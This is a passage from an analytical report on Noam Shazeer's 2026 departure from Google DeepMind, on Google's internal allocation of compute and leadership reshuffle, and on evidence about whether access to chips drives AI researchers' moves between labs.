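The explanation is weaker for Shazeer's 2026 departure. 虎嗅网 published its analysis within a day of his announcement, before anyone had reported the cut, and relied heavily on events in 2021. Since then Google had put Gemini into Search and many other products, so the complaint that it wouldn't release a chatbot no longer applied. Shazeer also knew the company well when he agreed to return. Bureaucracy had been there throughout his second and third stints in AI research, so something else would have to explain why he left in June.

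If managers moved his team's chips to London as part of a reorganization, and Shazeer thought the process was slow, political or wrong, he might have seen the cut as another example of what was wrong with Google. A complaint about bureaucracy and a complaint about compute would then be about the same event.

### Gemini's slump and low morale

Gemini 3 outperformed its rivals in late 2025, but by the following spring Google was behind again. In April 2026 Sergey Brin urged hundreds of DeepMind employees at a town hall to move faster, according to a report carried by the exchange operator Euronext. Google unveiled Gemini 3.5 Pro in May and promised it for June, then missed that date and another in mid-July, Nolan reported. The model was delayed because it lagged behind rivals in internal tests in areas such as coding, according to the Euronext report.

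In July, Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* drew on interviews with half a dozen current and former DeepMind employees. Some said they were burned out from feeling a step behind competitors. One who had worked on training models said Google had neglected agentic coding, in which an AI system writes and tests software over many steps, while it hurried to defend its search business against ChatGPT. An engineer told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time".

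Shazeer probably knew more about Gemini's problems than almost anyone, and he would have known how 3.5 Pro was doing before the public did. If he expected Google to stay behind, he had a good reason to accept an offer from a company that was ahead. This fits his choice of OpenAI reasonably well. It also fits the timing, since he announced his move in the month when Google was supposed to release the model.

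But Shazeer was one of the people in charge. He may have shared the employees' complaints about Google's priorities, or the complaints may have been partly about decisions he had made or accepted. None of the employees is known to have said what he thought. The interviews also came after he left, and his departure was one of the things that had hurt morale.

Google denied that low morale was causing shortfalls in its models. It told Axios that it had lost a smaller proportion of its AI staff in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that more than 90% of the people it offered AI jobs accepted. Those figures are fair evidence against claims of a mass exodus, but they do little to explain why Shazeer left.

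Some DeepMind employees were unhappy that Google had agreed in April to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks, and several people resigned over it. This is an unlikely motive for Shazeer, because OpenAI had signed a similar deal. Anthropic had refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, so a researcher leaving over military work would have had more reason to go there.

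### The deleted posts

In 2025 The Information reported that Shazeer had argued with colleagues on Google's internal forums about transgender identity, the Gaza conflict and other topics, and that Google had deleted some of his posts. That spring, in a discussion about supporting transgender and nonbinary colleagues, he wrote that he did not believe people have an attribute called gender.

Huxiu (虎嗅网) reported that Google had also restricted Shazeer's posting, and listed the dispute over this among his reasons for leaving. This explanation has the least evidence of any. He may well have resented the restriction, but he stayed for more than a year afterwards, and no one who worked with him is known to have linked it to his departure. It also isn't clear that OpenAI would let him write more freely on its own forums.

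### Hassabis's reply

Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, treated the departures as normal for the industry. In the Cannes interview that Google's spokesperson had pointed to, he told Semafor that tech had never had such a "ferociously competitive" job market.

Hassabis had an obvious interest in playing down the losses, and he did not say why Shazeer had left. But when rival labs are always making offers, as he described, a fairly small disappointment can be enough to make a senior researcher leave. That makes it more plausible that the cut triggered Shazeer's exit, though less plausible that it would have driven him out in a calmer market.

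### Which explanations can be true together

Nearly all of these explanations are compatible. Shazeer could have been frustrated with Gemini's progress and attracted by a research job and shares in OpenAI before the cut pushed him into a decision. But each explanation would lead us to expect different facts if it was the decisive one.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find if it was decisive | What is publicly known |
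|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Serious talks with OpenAI began after the cut, and OpenAI promised him chips | Neither the date of the talks nor any promise |
| Lost influence | Google overruled him on other important decisions | No other such decision |
| OpenAI shares | He received a very large grant and seriously considered Anthropic too | Nothing about the grant or other offers |
| Architecture research | He had decided to take the job before the cut | Altman had long wanted to work with him |
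| Bureaucracy | He complained about approvals or reorganizations in 2026 | Frustration in 2021, but no later complaint |
| Gemini's slump | He thought Google's plan would keep it behind | His colleagues' complaints, but not his view |
| Deleted posts | He sought more freedom to post at work | He stayed for over a year after the dispute |

Gemini's slump could also have caused both the cut and the exit, by leading managers to reorganize pretraining and Shazeer to look elsewhere. The cut would then have come shortly before his exit without causing it. John Jumper left the same week with no reported cut to his computing power, so Google could evidently lose a leading researcher that month for other reasons.

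The cut probably contributed to Shazeer's exit, though it probably affected when he left more than whether he left. It is the only event close to his departure that reporters have tied to him personally. The morale problems, the prospect of a listing and the bureaucracy affected hundreds of his colleagues, most of whom stayed. But OpenAI had also wanted him for a decade, the job there suited him, and the product he worked on was falling behind. He might well have left within a year or so even if his team had kept its chips.

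It would help to know whether Google offered to give the chips back. The company was already paying large retention bonuses to some DeepMind staff, according to Nolan, so it presumably tried to keep Shazeer if it had the chance. If he turned down a firm offer of more computing power, as Anna Goldie did when she left to found her startup, a shortage of chips was probably not his main reason for leaving. If Google refused to return the chips, the case that he left because of the cut would be much stronger.

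## July to November 2026: who controls Google's computing power

On August 5, 2026, seven weeks after Shazeer announced he was joining OpenAI, Google changed the leadership of Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become the division's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had been chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president and now reports directly to Sundar Pichai. Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, who had led Gemini with Shazeer, left the same day to found a startup. Alphabet's shares fell 4%.

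In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis put Kavukcuoglu in charge of both Gemini and frontier AI research but announced no new rules for dividing up compute. Cai (2026), in the Reuters investigation *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, reports that a Google spokesperson said Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on DeepMind's major decisions. Under Hassabis, DeepMind had pursued a wider range of research than its rivals. Kavukcuoglu now has to deliver Gemini while also running the projects that compete with it for chips.

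Less changed that day than the new titles suggest. Five people told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu had been overseeing model development for more than a year. Semafor reported, according to The Decoder, that Hassabis had found management unfulfilling and had handed over daily operations about a year earlier. The Week quoted the technology writer M.G. Siegler, who called the situation "less dire than it may seem".

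If Kavukcuoglu was already running model development, the June shift of chips from Shazeer's project to London probably fell within his responsibilities. No report says he ordered it.

### Leadership moves to California

Google merged its two AI labs in 2023, but their researchers stayed on separate continents. This complicated decisions and frustrated people on both sides, according to *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), a Bloomberg article in The Straits Times. By August most of the leaders working on Gemini were in Mountain View, California, where Google has its headquarters. Kavukcuoglu and Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads an important coding project, had moved there from London.

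A dozen people also told the Financial Times that control was returning to Silicon Valley, according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind’s Hassabis steps aside*. A Google spokesperson disputed this, telling Nolan that power was not shifting to Mountain View, that much of DeepMind's leadership would stay in London, and that the division would keep its research autonomy. But two people told Reuters that Google had also moved several nontechnical teams from DeepMind into the parent company.

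All this makes it harder to read the June cut as a victory for London over California. A London team reportedly received the chips, but some London leaders were losing influence over Gemini's technical direction at about that time. A team's location is evidently a poor guide to who decides what resources it gets.

### Discovery Loop

Pichai's memo named only two of the departing founders: Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat, an engineer who had worked with Dean since Google's early days. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Google DeepMind shakeup* that the website of their startup, Discovery Loop, also listed Vinyals and Quoc Le, a co-founder of Google Brain. The company is a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose, and aims to speed up discoveries in machine learning, science and engineering. The founders announced it only weeks after coming up with the idea, when it had no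 staff or office.

Google said that Dean's exit and Hassabis's job change were unrelated, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*. Nothing published suggests that Dean left because of chips, and Pichai wrote that Dean wanted to try something new.

Google will be a founding investor in Discovery Loop and its cloud partner, so the startup will presumably run at least some of its experiments on Google's hardware. Neither side has disclosed how much money or compute is involved. *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes an established pattern in which leading researchers leave Google, raise money from outside investors and Google's own venture arm, and spend it on renting Nvidia chips from Google Cloud. Its example is David Silver, a DeepMind researcher whose startup Ineffable Intelligence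 raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round.

If Google has to lose people, this arrangement is fairly good for the company, which keeps a stake in their work and gets some of its money back as cloud revenue. As a customer with a contract, Dean may also have a firmer claim on Google's chips than his former staff do.

### Brin's part in directing resources

Sergey Brin no longer has an executive title but has been influencing how Google trains its models. One person familiar with his efforts told Reuters that he had used his implicit power as a founder to steer resources toward particular areas. One of these areas is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build better AI systems until they can do so without people. Brin had also urged key staff to commit fully to Gemini.

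At an event in June, Brin said that he will "poke and prod" Kavukcuoglu and the team, sometimes disruptively, but that Kavukcuoglu organizes the groups and gets them to deliver. That is compatible with what Reuters' source said, but neither Brin nor the source said how many chips moved because Brin wanted them to, or connected him to the cut to Shazeer's team.

Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, is also interested in self-improving AI. According to The Next Web, he has called it a key part of the case for investing in AI and admitted that current revenue can't justify the spending. A founder with strong views can help a lab commit early to an expensive idea, but researchers with different ideas then have to convince the founder too.

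Brin was impatient because Gemini 3.5 Pro was late and still behind its rivals in coding. Two people told Reuters that limited computing capacity and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left coding with too few resources. More chips would have solved only part of that problem, because Google also needed someone who could choose between the projects those leaders were defending.

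### Whether Google Cloud won

Senior leaders in Google's cloud division expected Kavukcuoglu's appointment to ease their conflict with DeepMind over TPUs, according to another of Reuters' sources. He had been the main contact between the two divisions even before he moved to California, and colleagues saw him as more interested in commercial uses of AI than Hassabis was.

The conflict could ease if Kavukcuoglu gave up chips that Hassabis would have fought for, or if he asked for the same number but got along better with the people who run the cloud business. He might also settle disputes faster because he reports to Pichai. The expectation that the conflict would ease comes from one person's account of what other executives thought, so it is weak evidence that DeepMind would get fewer chips.

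Kan and colleagues were the most pessimistic. Two days after the reshuffle, they wrote that Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, had won the contest for compute. They no longer considered DeepMind a frontier lab and thought its odds of reaching the state of the art again had "dropped to zero".

Their argument starts with Google's sales to Anthropic. They estimated that more than 20% of the TPUs Google would ship from the third quarter of 2026 to the end of 2027 would go directly to Anthropic, on top of the hundreds of thousands that Anthropic already rented. They believed that Meta and SpaceX rented out spare chips on terms that let them take the chips back when their own researchers needed them. Google had instead signed long contracts with Gemini's strongest competitors. This contrast may be overstated, since SpaceX's deal to supply Google runs until June 2029.

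They also argued that Google had a financial incentive to put other businesses ahead of Gemini. They estimated that Gemini was bringing in $12 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026, and that Google's sales of computing power and other companies' AI models would reach about $200 billion a year by the end of 2027.

That comparison is unfair to Gemini because it sets a forecast for late 2027 against a figure for mid-2026 and leaves out what Gemini does for Google's other products. Search and related businesses earned $63.35 billion in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), and Pichai credited AI with the fastest growth in search queries in five years. If Google let Gemini fall far behind, it would risk a much larger business than the $12 billion.

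The growth in Gemini's use among developers was also less discouraging than Kan and colleagues made it sound. The number of tokens that Gemini processed for developers rose from 10 billion a minute to 16 billion in the first quarter and to 22 billion in the second, an increase of 6 billion each time. The growth rate they cited fell from 60% to 38% because the second increase was measured against a larger total.

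The bigger problem is that DeepMind could get more chips even as its share of Google's total shrinks. Suppose Google has 1 million chips and DeepMind uses half of them. A year later Google has 2.5 million, but customers have taken so many that DeepMind's share is down to 30%. DeepMind then has 750,000 chips, 50% more than before, so Gemini could still improve considerably even though Google Cloud's share has grown.

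DeepMind could still lose ground to its rivals. If a rival also started with 500,000 chips and quadrupled its stock, roughly the rate at which Anthropic's compute spending has been growing, it would have 2 million.

Kan and colleagues considered the opposite case, that new leaders starting afresh might improve Google's chances. They dismissed it because they blamed Google's slow and cautious culture rather than any individual.

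### Gemini 4 as a test

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, at first for a small group of testers working mostly on cyber defense, according to *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026). Two weeks later, Google opened it to developers, businesses and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*).

*Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026), citing Google's post, reported that Argon came first on the Vals Index, which tests models on work in finance, law, tax and coding. *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), a check of the launch by the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, found that Argon's lead was 1.9 points over a model that Google had left off its own chart. In Google's table of 19 comparisons, Argon beat the rivals shown on 13, tied on one and trailed on five. The Vals result is better evidence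 than the table because Google had measured Argon's score itself on ten of the 19.

On November 19 Google replaced Argon in the Gemini app with a newer model, Gemini 4 Neon, which ranked third on the overall performance index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (Constantin 2026, *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*). In August Artificial Analysis's chief executive had placed Google's best model behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs.

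| What Kan and colleagues expected | What had happened by late November |
|---|---|
| Google Cloud's growth would speed up | Annual growth rose from 82% in the second quarter to 103% in the third |
| Gemini 4 would not reverse Google's decline | Neon ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index |
| Google would not reach the state of the art again | Argon led the Vals Index, but Neon did not lead the Artificial Analysis index |
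| Meta and SpaceX would probably both pass Google by the end of 2026 | Neon's third place makes this look unlikely |

They were right about the cloud business but mostly wrong that Gemini had no chance of catching up. Ten weeks later, Google came first on a broad outside test, though it has not regained the clear overall lead it briefly had with Gemini 3.

Argon is weaker evidence about the reshuffle. Google told investors in July that pretraining for Gemini 4 was under way, so it had chosen the model's design and set aside chips for it before Hassabis stepped back. Shazeer may have contributed to the design, since he co-led Gemini until June.

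In October, Google DeepMind attributed Argon's scoring above the division's usual trend to more compute and organizational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This is the most direct evidence that Gemini was getting more chips while Google Cloud was selling so many. DeepMind did not say how many more, or how much of the gain came from compute rather than from better organization.

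It also didn't say where the additional compute came from. Google was adding new TPUs throughout the year, but it could also have taken chips from smaller research projects. In that case, Argon's success would be partly due to the kind of decision that took chips away from Shazeer's team.

Brin's interest in self-improving AI is harder to assess. In October DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. AI was writing most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Yet in an interview that The News International reported on November 29, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. AI's contribution may have grown quickly in those weeks, but he was more likely using the term loosely, to mean any use of AI in building the next model.

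### What the third-quarter results show about capacity

Google Cloud's revenue reached $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and its operating profit tripled in a year to $11.1 billion. Three months earlier, in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) had reported 82% growth, so the business's growth was still accelerating. Google must have delivered much more computing power to customers than it had in the spring.

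It also seems to have been working through its commitments faster. In April, the cloud backlog equaled about 23 quarters of revenue at the rate then. By October, Alphabet's backlog was larger in dollars but equaled about 18 quarters of cloud revenue.

If Google is selling more TPUs outright, revenue overstates the growth in capacity, because a sale brings in at once what a rental would bring in over years. Kan and colleagues estimate that such sales bring in about $35 billion per gigawatt. They also estimate that Google sold $1.2 billion of TPUs in the second quarter, which implies only about 34 megawatts of hardware. Delivering a gigawatt in one quarter would more than double the cloud division's revenue for that quarter.

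Alphabet was meanwhile building as fast as it could afford to. Its capital spending in the quarter, which Gerut called a record, was $51.4 billion, more than its operating profit of $40.6 billion. Rijo found commitments of $1.08 trillion, stretching past 2031, in the quarterly filing.

None of these figures shows how many chips DeepMind received. Google's stated rule that DeepMind's frontier research comes first stayed the same, but responsibility for applying it inside DeepMind changed. No report describes a new guarantee for individual teams, a new appeals process or a limit on how quickly managers can take chips away.

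Google's products also limit how much computing power its researchers can get. The Gemini app reached 1 billion users by October. Semafor argued that running the most powerful models in all of Google's products would be astronomically expensive, that the world probably doesn't have enough compute for it, and that most users won't care as long as the products work. Neon fits a strategy of using cheaper models in products. It costs developers $3 per million input tokens, while Argon's price was due to rise to $4 when an introductory offer ended on November 30. Prices are an imperfect guide to costs, but a cheaper model in the app probably leaves more chips for other work.

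### Why concentrating compute can help Gemini and still drive people away

Suppose a lab has 10,000 chips. It uses 6,000 for its main model and gives 500 to each of eight smaller projects. If it then moves 3,000 chips from the smaller projects to the main model, the main model has 9,000 and the smaller projects have 125 each.

| | Chips before | Chips after | Estimated change in rate of progress |
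|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 6,000 | 9,000 | 20% faster |
| Each of eight smaller projects | 500 | 125 | 46% slower |

The estimates use Greenblatt's formula and assume that the number of researchers on each project stays the same. The lab may be right to make this trade. If the main model supports most of its business and is behind its rivals, 20% faster progress could be worth more than all eight projects together. But work on those projects slows by nearly half, and the people on them still lose experiments even if the main model succeeds.

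Some researchers outside the main project can join it. Others came to the lab to study something else, or think the main model's design is wrong, and have good reason to look for another employer. Pooling chips for one large run can also be hard on people inside the main project, because the lab has to choose one design, and a senior researcher who argued for a different one may have no chips left to show that it works.

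Google's reshuffle put many people in this position. Three people told Reuters that staff who reported to some of the departing leaders had been unusually free to do research unrelated to training Gemini. Google did not immediately say what would happen to those teams or their projects. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu assured employees that daily work would stay the same, but made clear that the priority was to catch up with Gemini's rivals.

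The lab may take years to notice what it has lost. Shazeer's work on mixture of experts came out about six years before Google began building Gemini. If a Google researcher gave up on something equally useful this year for lack of chips, the loss would not have affected Gemini 4's scores.

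## Whether access to computing power decides where researchers work

Fortune (2026) reported in June, a few days after Shazeer announced his move, that Google DeepMind once bragged that nobody ever left. In August, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported that by the third quarter of 2026 DeepMind was hiring about two researchers and engineers for every one who left, down from about twelve in the second quarter of 2023. These figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks where technical staff work. Of the people who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

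### What the ratio measures

Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people at ten companies. It counted research scientists and several kinds of engineers but left out managers and executives, so it may have missed some of the best-known departures. It compiled the data in August, before the third quarter ended, so the latest ratio is provisional.

The 12-to-1 ratio may also be unusually high because DeepMind merged with Google Brain during that quarter, in April 2023. If Zeki counted Brain's researchers as new arrivals, the fall since then looks steeper than it was.

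Even an accurate ratio can fall without more people leaving. A lab that loses 50 people a year and hires 600 has a ratio of 12 to 1. If it cuts hiring to 100 and still loses 50, the ratio drops to 2 to 1. In general, with both rates measured against the staff at the start of the period:

$$\frac{\text{arrivals}}{\text{departures}} = 1 + \frac{\text{growth rate}}{\text{exit rate}}$$

Fast-growing labs therefore get high ratios almost automatically. The table shows Zeki's figures alongside an earlier measure from the venture capital firm SignalFire, reported in Fortune (2025). SignalFire measured the share of employees hired over the previous two years who were still at each company.

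| | Arrivals per departure (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) | Recent hires kept (SignalFire, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 67% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | not reported | 64% |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 78% |

Putting the growth rates into the formula gives exit rates of roughly 7% a year for Anthropic and 21% for OpenAI. These estimates are crude because the growth rates cover several years and the ratios cover only one, but they suggest that Anthropic's high ratio isn't just a result of rapid hiring.

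DeepMind comes last on Zeki's measure and a close second on SignalFire's. Its retention may have become much worse between 2025 and 2026, or its ratio may mostly reflect slower hiring than at the younger labs. SignalFire also found that engineers were almost 11 times as likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic as the other way. If SignalFire didn't adjust for size, some of that gap comes from the difference in size between the labs. When 1% of a 5,000-person lab and 1% of a 1,000-person lab each move to the other, five times as many people leave the larger lab, even though neither lab is more attractive.

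### Does the pattern fit a shortage of chips?

These figures don't include anyone's reasons for moving, but they are not very close to what one would expect if researchers mainly went where there was more computing power.

Anthropic gains the most researchers, yet it has been badly short of computing power and rents much of what it has from Google. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at its 2026 developer conference that the company had planned to grow about tenfold that year and might grow 80-fold, according to a New York Times report that Parekh quotes in *AI*. In the spring, Anthropic had frequent outages and limited customers' use at peak hours, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Low (2026) reposted.

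But a company that is short of chips for customers can still give its researchers plenty. Compute per person is a better measure of what matters to a researcher, and it has probably risen quickly at both Anthropic and OpenAI. If Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year and its technical staff grows 2.5-fold, spending per person rises by about 60% a year. For OpenAI, with threefold growth in spending, the increase is about 50%. DeepMind's staff has grown more slowly, so it would have had to roughly double its compute every year to match this growth per person. Google hasn't published the figure needed to check whether it did. The estimates also include chips that serve users, so they are only a rough guide to what researchers get.

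Meta fits the compute explanation less well. Axios reported that Meta is among Nvidia's largest customers and owns most of its data centers, but its ratio was only 3 to 1 in 2025 and it kept fewer of its recent hires than the other three companies. Meta did attract a fifth of the people who left DeepMind, but DeepMind staff attributed such moves to aggressive, cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft. Those offers probably explain the moves better than Meta's chips do.

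In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, DeepMind's share of research and advanced-engineering hires fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Anthropic and Mistral, a French AI company with far less computing power than Google, gained the most there. Someone who leaves DeepMind for Mistral is unlikely to be seeking a bigger share of a giant training run, although a small lab may offer more control over a modest number of chips.

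The timing also fits poorly with compute as the cause, because engineers were already moving to Anthropic when SignalFire published its figures in mid-2025, months before Google promised Anthropic up to a million TPUs. But some of Google's researchers were already short of chips by 2024, so compute may still have been a cause.

### Which specialists are leaving

If a lack of chips were driving researchers out, one might expect DeepMind to lose the heaviest users first. Zeki found that specialists in large language models and multimodal systems (models that handle images or sound as well as text) made up 19.2% of leavers but only 15.6% of joiners, which it called a net loss. DeepMind also had a net loss in computer vision, but net gains in robotics and machine learning for science.

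The term "net loss" is misleading here. If two people joined DeepMind for each one who left, 100 leavers would include about 19 of these specialists and 200 joiners about 31, so DeepMind would have gained specialists overall. Their number would have fallen only if fewer than about 1.2 people had joined for each one who left over the year.

Language-model specialists are also the people rivals most want to hire, and Google gives Gemini first claim on chips. A bidding war therefore explains these specialists' departures at least as well as access to computing power does.

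The AlphaFold2 paper, published in 2021, lists 29 authors, 13 of whom have left DeepMind. If 10% of a group leaves every year, about 12 of 29 will have gone after five years, though Nolan describes DeepMind's losses as heavy. The Financial Times reported in July that DeepMind had moved most of the original authors to other work over the preceding year, including projects related to Gemini. This suggests that reassigning researchers can unsettle a team, as reassigning chips can.

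### What people at DeepMind said

Three current and two former employees told Nolan that people left because of rivals' pay, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and shares in companies about to go public, but none of the five mentioned compute. Five people are a small sample, and other employees complained to Bloomberg and CNBC about access to TPUs. Still, it would be odd for all five to leave out a shortage of chips if it were the main reason.

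Some of them thought DeepMind's character had changed. A former engineer said that "anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining an AI research lab," and that Google then asked them to build products. In 2025 the lab also introduced tougher reviews of papers and a six-month embargo on some sensitive ones. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said the decline in its hiring figures coincided with the tighter rules. This is weak evidence at best, because the rules became public only two months before SignalFire's figures did, too late to explain much of the earlier movement to Anthropic.

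This complaint overlaps with the one about chips, since a lab organized around Gemini has less compute to spare for long-term science. Axios also reports that many developers believe AGI is close, which has intensified the competition for staff. These developers have a reason to join whichever lab they expect to reach AGI first, regardless of how much compute they would get there.

### Surveys of researchers

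The most thorough survey on the subject is now old. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked more than 400 AI researchers about their projects and what limited them. CSET's *Compute Survey 2022* dates the survey to June and July of that year, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

More of the surveyed researchers named talent than compute as important to a project's success. Talent also ranked ahead of compute as a limit on their choice of projects and as a use for extra money. They rejected projects for lack of data more often than for lack of compute. *Resource Democratization*, a later paper by Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues based on the same survey, presented the results as contrary to the popular view that compute is the main barrier to AI research.

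Compute mattered more once a project was under way. Over three quarters of researchers cited trouble getting enough of it as a reason for revising projects, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. A shortage may change what people work on well before it makes them look for another job. Andrew Dai said colleagues at Google chose short-term questions that were more likely to get chips.

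CSET came closest to asking about job moves in its questions to academics. Most academics didn't name compute as a major factor that could make them leave for industry, even though they reported more often than industry researchers that their needs were growing faster than their access. If compute strongly determined where AI researchers work, the effect should have been visible at universities in 2022 before most other places. But the academics who cared most about large experiments may already have left, so CSET would no longer have counted them as academics.

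In CSET's survey, researchers who used a lot of compute were more worried about running short and more likely to want to spend extra money on it. People at frontier labs resemble these researchers more than they resemble the average respondent. Micah Musser, lead author of CSET's report, argued that policy should serve the AI field as a whole, "not just … a few important but anomalous language models". Gemini and its rivals are such models, so CSET's overall averages are a poor guide to how someone like Shazeer would react to a cut.

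In a newer survey of AI practitioners by Prolific, which sells human feedback and other data to AI developers, only 15% named compute and other resource constraints as their biggest bottleneck in safety and alignment work. Larger shares cited limits on human feedback (30%), problems with evaluating models (24%) or gaps in theory (22%). Prolific has a commercial interest in the most common answer, and its question was about safety work rather than employers. Neither organization asked people who had moved between frontier labs whether compute was the reason.

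### Compute as a recruiting offer

Companies clearly think chips help them recruit. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised that its new superintelligence lab would have by far the most compute per researcher. The pitch makes sense for a small, rich team. For example, a lab with 60,000 research chips and 300 researchers would have 200 chips per person, while one with 200,000 chips and 4,000 researchers would have 50.

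An average like this is a poor guide to what a new recruit will get. If the smaller lab puts 80% of its chips into one training run, the remaining 12,000 come to 40 per person. Managers can also change the split after a researcher has joined. Unlike a salary, which is in the contract, a promise of compute can be hard to enforce, as OpenAI's Superalignment team found.

Investors now make similar offers to founders. In October, Clark and colleagues reported in The Wall Street Journal that venture capital firms were advertising access to AI chips to win over startups. Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies, set up a GPU cluster for its startups in July, according to *硅谷AI现状* from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. The investor Radical Ventures helps its companies arrange contracts with suppliers. The Deccan Herald reported in 2023 that startups and their investors were already going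 to great lengths to find GPUs.

The offer had become more valuable by 2026 because renting had become harder. The one-year rental price of an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis figures cited by 量子位. Renting 1,000 chips for a year would have cost a startup $14.9 million at the October price and $20.6 million at the March price. Some cloud companies also began to demand multi-year contracts, up to 30% of the price in advance, and even a guarantor. A 30% advance on just one year's rental of those 1,000 chips would be about $6.2 million at the March price.

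By late 2026 it was therefore harder to leave Google and rent chips, as Dai and other founders had done. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reported in November that even startups whose business is leasing capacity from cloud companies and reselling it were struggling to find enough, and that some were buying their own chips. The shortage that makes a researcher want to leave a big lab can also make it harder to start a company, though an investor with a GPU cluster removes some of that difficulty.

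### Executives and rivals in the hunt for chips

The Journal's reporters found that power struggles over compute were becoming more frequent at companies and that executives had to step in personally. In the report that Low reposted, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that hunting for computing power at short notice takes up much of her time. OpenAI was processing 15 billion tokens a minute for developers in late March, up from six billion in October 2025.

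量子位 reports that Sergey Brin sometimes redirected resources at Google himself, which Reuters had also found. It also reports that Demis Hassabis had long complained that projects lacked compute, and that this played some part in his decision to step down as DeepMind's chief executive. If this is true, even the head of the lab couldn't get the chips he wanted.

It is uncertain whether access to computing power decides where researchers work. 量子位 cites only unnamed foreign media for its account of Google, and it says outright that Shazeer left for lack of compute, a stronger claim than the Journal made. Semafor said Hassabis moved because he had found management unfulfilling.

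The shortage also pushed competitors into deals with one another. Clark and colleagues cite Elon Musk and Amodei, whose companies worked together to secure computing power. Amodei had first asked Meta for capacity but was turned down, according to 量子位. In May, Anthropic agreed to take more than 300 megawatts from SpaceX, with delivery that month, and raised the usage limits for its coding tool and developer service. So the new chips seem to have helped customers first, although they could also have freed other chips for research. SpaceX's AI business took in $2.56 billion in the quarter it reported in August, 247% more than a year earlier.

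San Francisco Compute vets data centers and rents their capacity to AI companies, from Nvidia to small startups. Its chief technology officer, Eric Park, travels the world looking for unused machines. In the spring he was searching in rural America. 量子位 reports that the company collected servers from an old chicken coop.

Deals between rivals may also make TPUs less of a reason to join Google, because a researcher no longer has to work there to use them. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that, in the last week of October, OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs, and Oracle became the first major cloud company outside Google to offer them. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic tied roughly $400 billion of its compute commitments to the same chips. If OpenAI buys the chips, Shazeer could test his ideas on TPUs again, with OpenAI rather than Google deciding how many he gets.
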